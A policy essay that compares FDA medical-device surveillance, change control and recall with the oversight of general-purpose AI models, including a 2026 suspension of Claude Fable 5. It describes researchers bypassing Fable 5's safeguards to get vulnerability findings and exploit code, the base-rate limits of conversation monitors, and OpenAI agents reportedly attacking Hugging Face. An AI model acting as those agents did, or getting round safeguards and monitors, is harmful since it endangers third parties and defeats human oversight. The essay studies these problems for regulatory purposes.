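The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device when reports leave a question about it unanswered. The agency may make such a study a condition of premarket approval, or order one later under section 522 of the device law. In May 2011 it used section 522 to order studies from every American seller of metal-on-metal total hips, but DePuy had already withdrawn the ASR by then. Section 522 generally limits these studies to three years unless the manufacturer agrees to more, which is short for an implant that should last decades. The Paragon Health Institute notes that the FDA considers its authority limited and its resources too small for much more surveillance of this kind.

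Manufacturers often do not finish the studies they owe after approval. The makers of the drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 31 per cent of their commitments five years later. A company has to complete the studies required for approval before it can sell its product, but once it is earning money from sales, it has less reason to finish a new study that may only bring bad news.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that, even after approval, a company that will need the regulator's permission for its next product has an incentive to keep the regulator's good opinion. This incentive is weaker for a company with only one product. For certain approvals, including those of breakthrough devices, the FDA also requires manufacturers to deliver postmarket data on time or risk losing the approval, according to MassDevice's *FDA requires more postmarket data to keep certain devices on the market*. But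 the agency may hesitate to withdraw an approval once doctors and patients have come to rely on the device.

Most recalls are voluntary. The FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, and it must then offer the manufacturer a hearing within ten days. A recall may involve relabelling or repairing a device as well as removing it. For an implant, a recall mainly prevents more people from receiving it. People who already had the ASR hip implant when it was recalled still had it in their bodies, and many of them needed scans and blood tests for years.

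### Changing an approved product

Surveillance is harder when the product keeps changing. The maker of a Class III device must submit a supplement to its original application before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. A new use usually needs clinical data, while a new part may need only laboratory tests. In 2004 the FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, through a supplement without a clinical trial. Some of the wires broke and gave patients painful, needless shocks, or failed to deliver a shock when one was needed. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the wires worldwide by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped selling them.

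Software makers may want to change their products every month, which would require many supplements. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

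The maker of the retina program might ask for permission to retrain it on new photographs and to add a second type of camera. The plan would not cover other eye diseases or the choice of treatment. Each new version would have to examine 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes never used in training, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it detects would have to be above 85 per cent. A similar rule would limit unnecessary referrals.

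Suppose a retrained version finds 880 of the 1,000 cases, or 88 per cent. The interval runs from 86 to 90 per cent, so the version passes. With 200 photographs, it would have failed at the same success rate, because the interval would have started at 83.5 per cent. The maker then tests the new camera separately, and the program finds 246 of 300 cases, or 82 per cent. The maker can release the new version for the old camera but not for the new one.

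Every version has to meet the same standard, so small losses cannot add up as they can in a chain of predicates. The 2022 law also prevents drift between companies by letting a competitor use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared, not one the maker changed under its plan.

### A change plan for a general-purpose model

The retina plan works because the program's task stays the same after each change. Developers often retrain a general-purpose model to give it new abilities, and they may not know what those abilities are until afterwards. They could not describe those abilities, or the tests for them, in a plan written beforehand.

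A developer could instead agree to limits on its updates. The regulator might allow any update that keeps the model's scores on biological and cyber tests below the approved levels, doesn't lower its refusal rate and gives it no new tools. A version that broke one of these limits would need a new review. This would suit the many small updates that correct errors or make answers clearer. But the limits would also allow an update that gave the model a dangerous ability nobody had written a test for.

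The plan would therefore also need a cap on the size of the change. A cap on compute alone would be a poor one, because later training can add abilities with little compute. For this reason, De Mooy wants regulators to look for important changes after the main training. A sensible plan might expire after six months or a fixed number of updates, whichever came first, and the developer would then repeat the full set of tests with the best methods available.

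Such a plan would work better for a model's safeguards. Device law already lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning or a quality check before the FDA has approved the change. An AI developer that discovers a way around its filters should likewise be able to close it the same day. Loosening a filter should require either permission or a test that the regulator has agreed to in advance. Tightening a filter can also do harm, since it may block people who were using the model to protect their own systems.

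### Counting harm from AI

Incident reporting for general-purpose models is only beginning. The EU and California require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and an official US advisory committee has called for a national system like the FDA's, according to Carpenter and Ezell. They expect standard methods to take considerable time and investment to develop, as they did in medicine. Government assessments of models may also go unpublished. De Mooy writes that within days of signing Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, to stop publishing them.

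A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows exactly how often people use it, a figure that MAUDE lacks for medical devices. The developer knows much less about the harm the model causes. It can see a request for a phishing email but not whether anyone lost money to it, and the victim does not know that a model wrote the email. After Hugging Face announced a break-in, even OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents.

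Medical AI is easier to monitor because hospitals record what happens to their patients. In 2021, researchers compared warnings from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, with patients' diagnoses and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported. The Paragon Health Institute proposes that hospitals with the same AI device pool such results in a registry, so that a fall in accuracy at one of them stands out. For devices that keep learning, it also suggests repeating the original tests at increasingly long intervals. This would reveal changes in the program but not in the patients or cameras, because the test data stay the same.

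The UK commission on medical AI wants continuous monitoring and a public source where patients can look up incidents involving a particular device. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in British hospitals, says in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the sepsis program supports his general point that pre-sale results may not last.

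Nobody has a comparable record of outcomes for public chatbots, so developers look for signs of misuse in the conversations. This is difficult because even an accurate monitor can flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day, one in a million is dangerous, and an automated monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it will flag 990 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones. Staff would have to read roughly 1,000 flagged conversations to find one dangerous one.

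The developer also has to keep the conversations long enough to investigate them. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the rule caused problems with customers but let the company study attacks on its safeguards. Thirty days may be enough to investigate a cyberattack that somebody notices within a week, but it would not be enough to trace a biological attack whose planning began a year earlier.

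AI also needs an equivalent of the device identifier. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check model names, aliases and routing rules to find out whether any of their software still called it. A company can't report which model failed unless it knows which one its product uses. A regulator could require every product to log the exact version of the model and its safeguards with each answer.

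### Switching a model off

A company that hosts its model can withdraw it within hours, faster than a manufacturer can recall a device. It can also take smaller steps, such as blocking one kind of request, closing an account or sending doubtful questions to a weaker model. But malicious code the model has already written still works after withdrawal, and competitors may have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

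A developer that has published a model's weights has none of these options, because "no authority anywhere can recall or pause" such a model, according to TechCentral. The developer can ask websites to remove the files and release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous version will keep their copies. A recall at least stops a defective hip implant from reaching new patients, whereas users can keep passing the weights on to others.

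Published weights help surveillance in one way, because independent researchers can examine them without the developer's permission and may find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. The researchers can then warn the public and help build defences, but they cannot remove a fault from copies that other people already have.

When a developer switches off a hosted model, the people who depend on it can be left without a tested replacement. Suppose the developer suddenly withdraws the general-purpose model behind the heart-failure chatbot. The hospital can close the chatbot or connect it to another model that nobody has tested it with. Greenberg Traurig similarly warns ordinary businesses that switching models may require new validation. The maker of a medical product could test a second model in advance and use a change control plan to get approval to fall back on it.

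### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave selected cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The company says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

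Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody.

The department used export-control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It is doubtful whether either covers a chatbot. Users receive answers but never the model's weights or code, and the department had earlier said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.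 Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic says the government had by then offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence originated with researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called this the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness"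 was to blame (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both sides accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This argument from marginal risk comes from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders would need the original prompts to check it. If it is right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have used the other models. The suspension was also poorly matched to the danger, since a bypass works as easily for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

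On 26 June the department let a list of named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

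The episode showed that the government can get a hosted model off the market in one evening. The decision behind it was much weaker than an FDA recall order. Anthropic bore the burden of proof, because it had to apply for a licence, but the letter set no standard that its evidence could meet and was to apply "until further notice". According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Regulators sometimes have to act before they have good evidence. The FDA's process suits that situation better, because the agency can issue an order quickly but must then offer a hearing within ten days and defend its decision.

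A common scale for the severity of a bypass would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The companies should not decide the final scores, since each would be rating faults in its own product. A regulator could adopt the scale and apply it itself.

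### Harms that come too late to learn from

Fable 5 was a mild test of surveillance, because nobody had reported an attack that used the bypass. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe harms may leave no chance to learn from them.

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot allows 100 frauds a day, each costing $1,000, and the developer takes 30 days to find and fix it. The losses come to $3 million, and the developer has 3,000 cases to learn from. Another flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of helping somebody cause a disaster that costs $100 billion. Over 30 days the expected loss is about $3 billion, but there is a 97 per cent chance that no disaster happens and the developer has no cases to learn from. The chance of a whole year without a disaster is 69 per cent, so a first year without one would be poor evidence that the flaw did not exist.

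Industries with rare disasters study near misses. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before a similar sequence caused the accident there 18 months later.

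AI developers have near misses too, such as a bypass that a friendly researcher finds first, or an agent that reaches the internet but does no damage. OpenAI had several such warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses to someone outside the company would make them harder to overlook and let other developers check their own systems for the same fault. Such a duty would be much less useful when there is no warning, such as when a person gets what he needs to cause harm from a model in one conversation.

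If a model's weights are published, most near misses would happen on other people's computers, where the developer cannot see them. The developer can therefore offer a regulator very little evidence or control after release in exchange for an easier approval. If such a model might help somebody cause a disaster, the regulator needs evidence before release that it will not.
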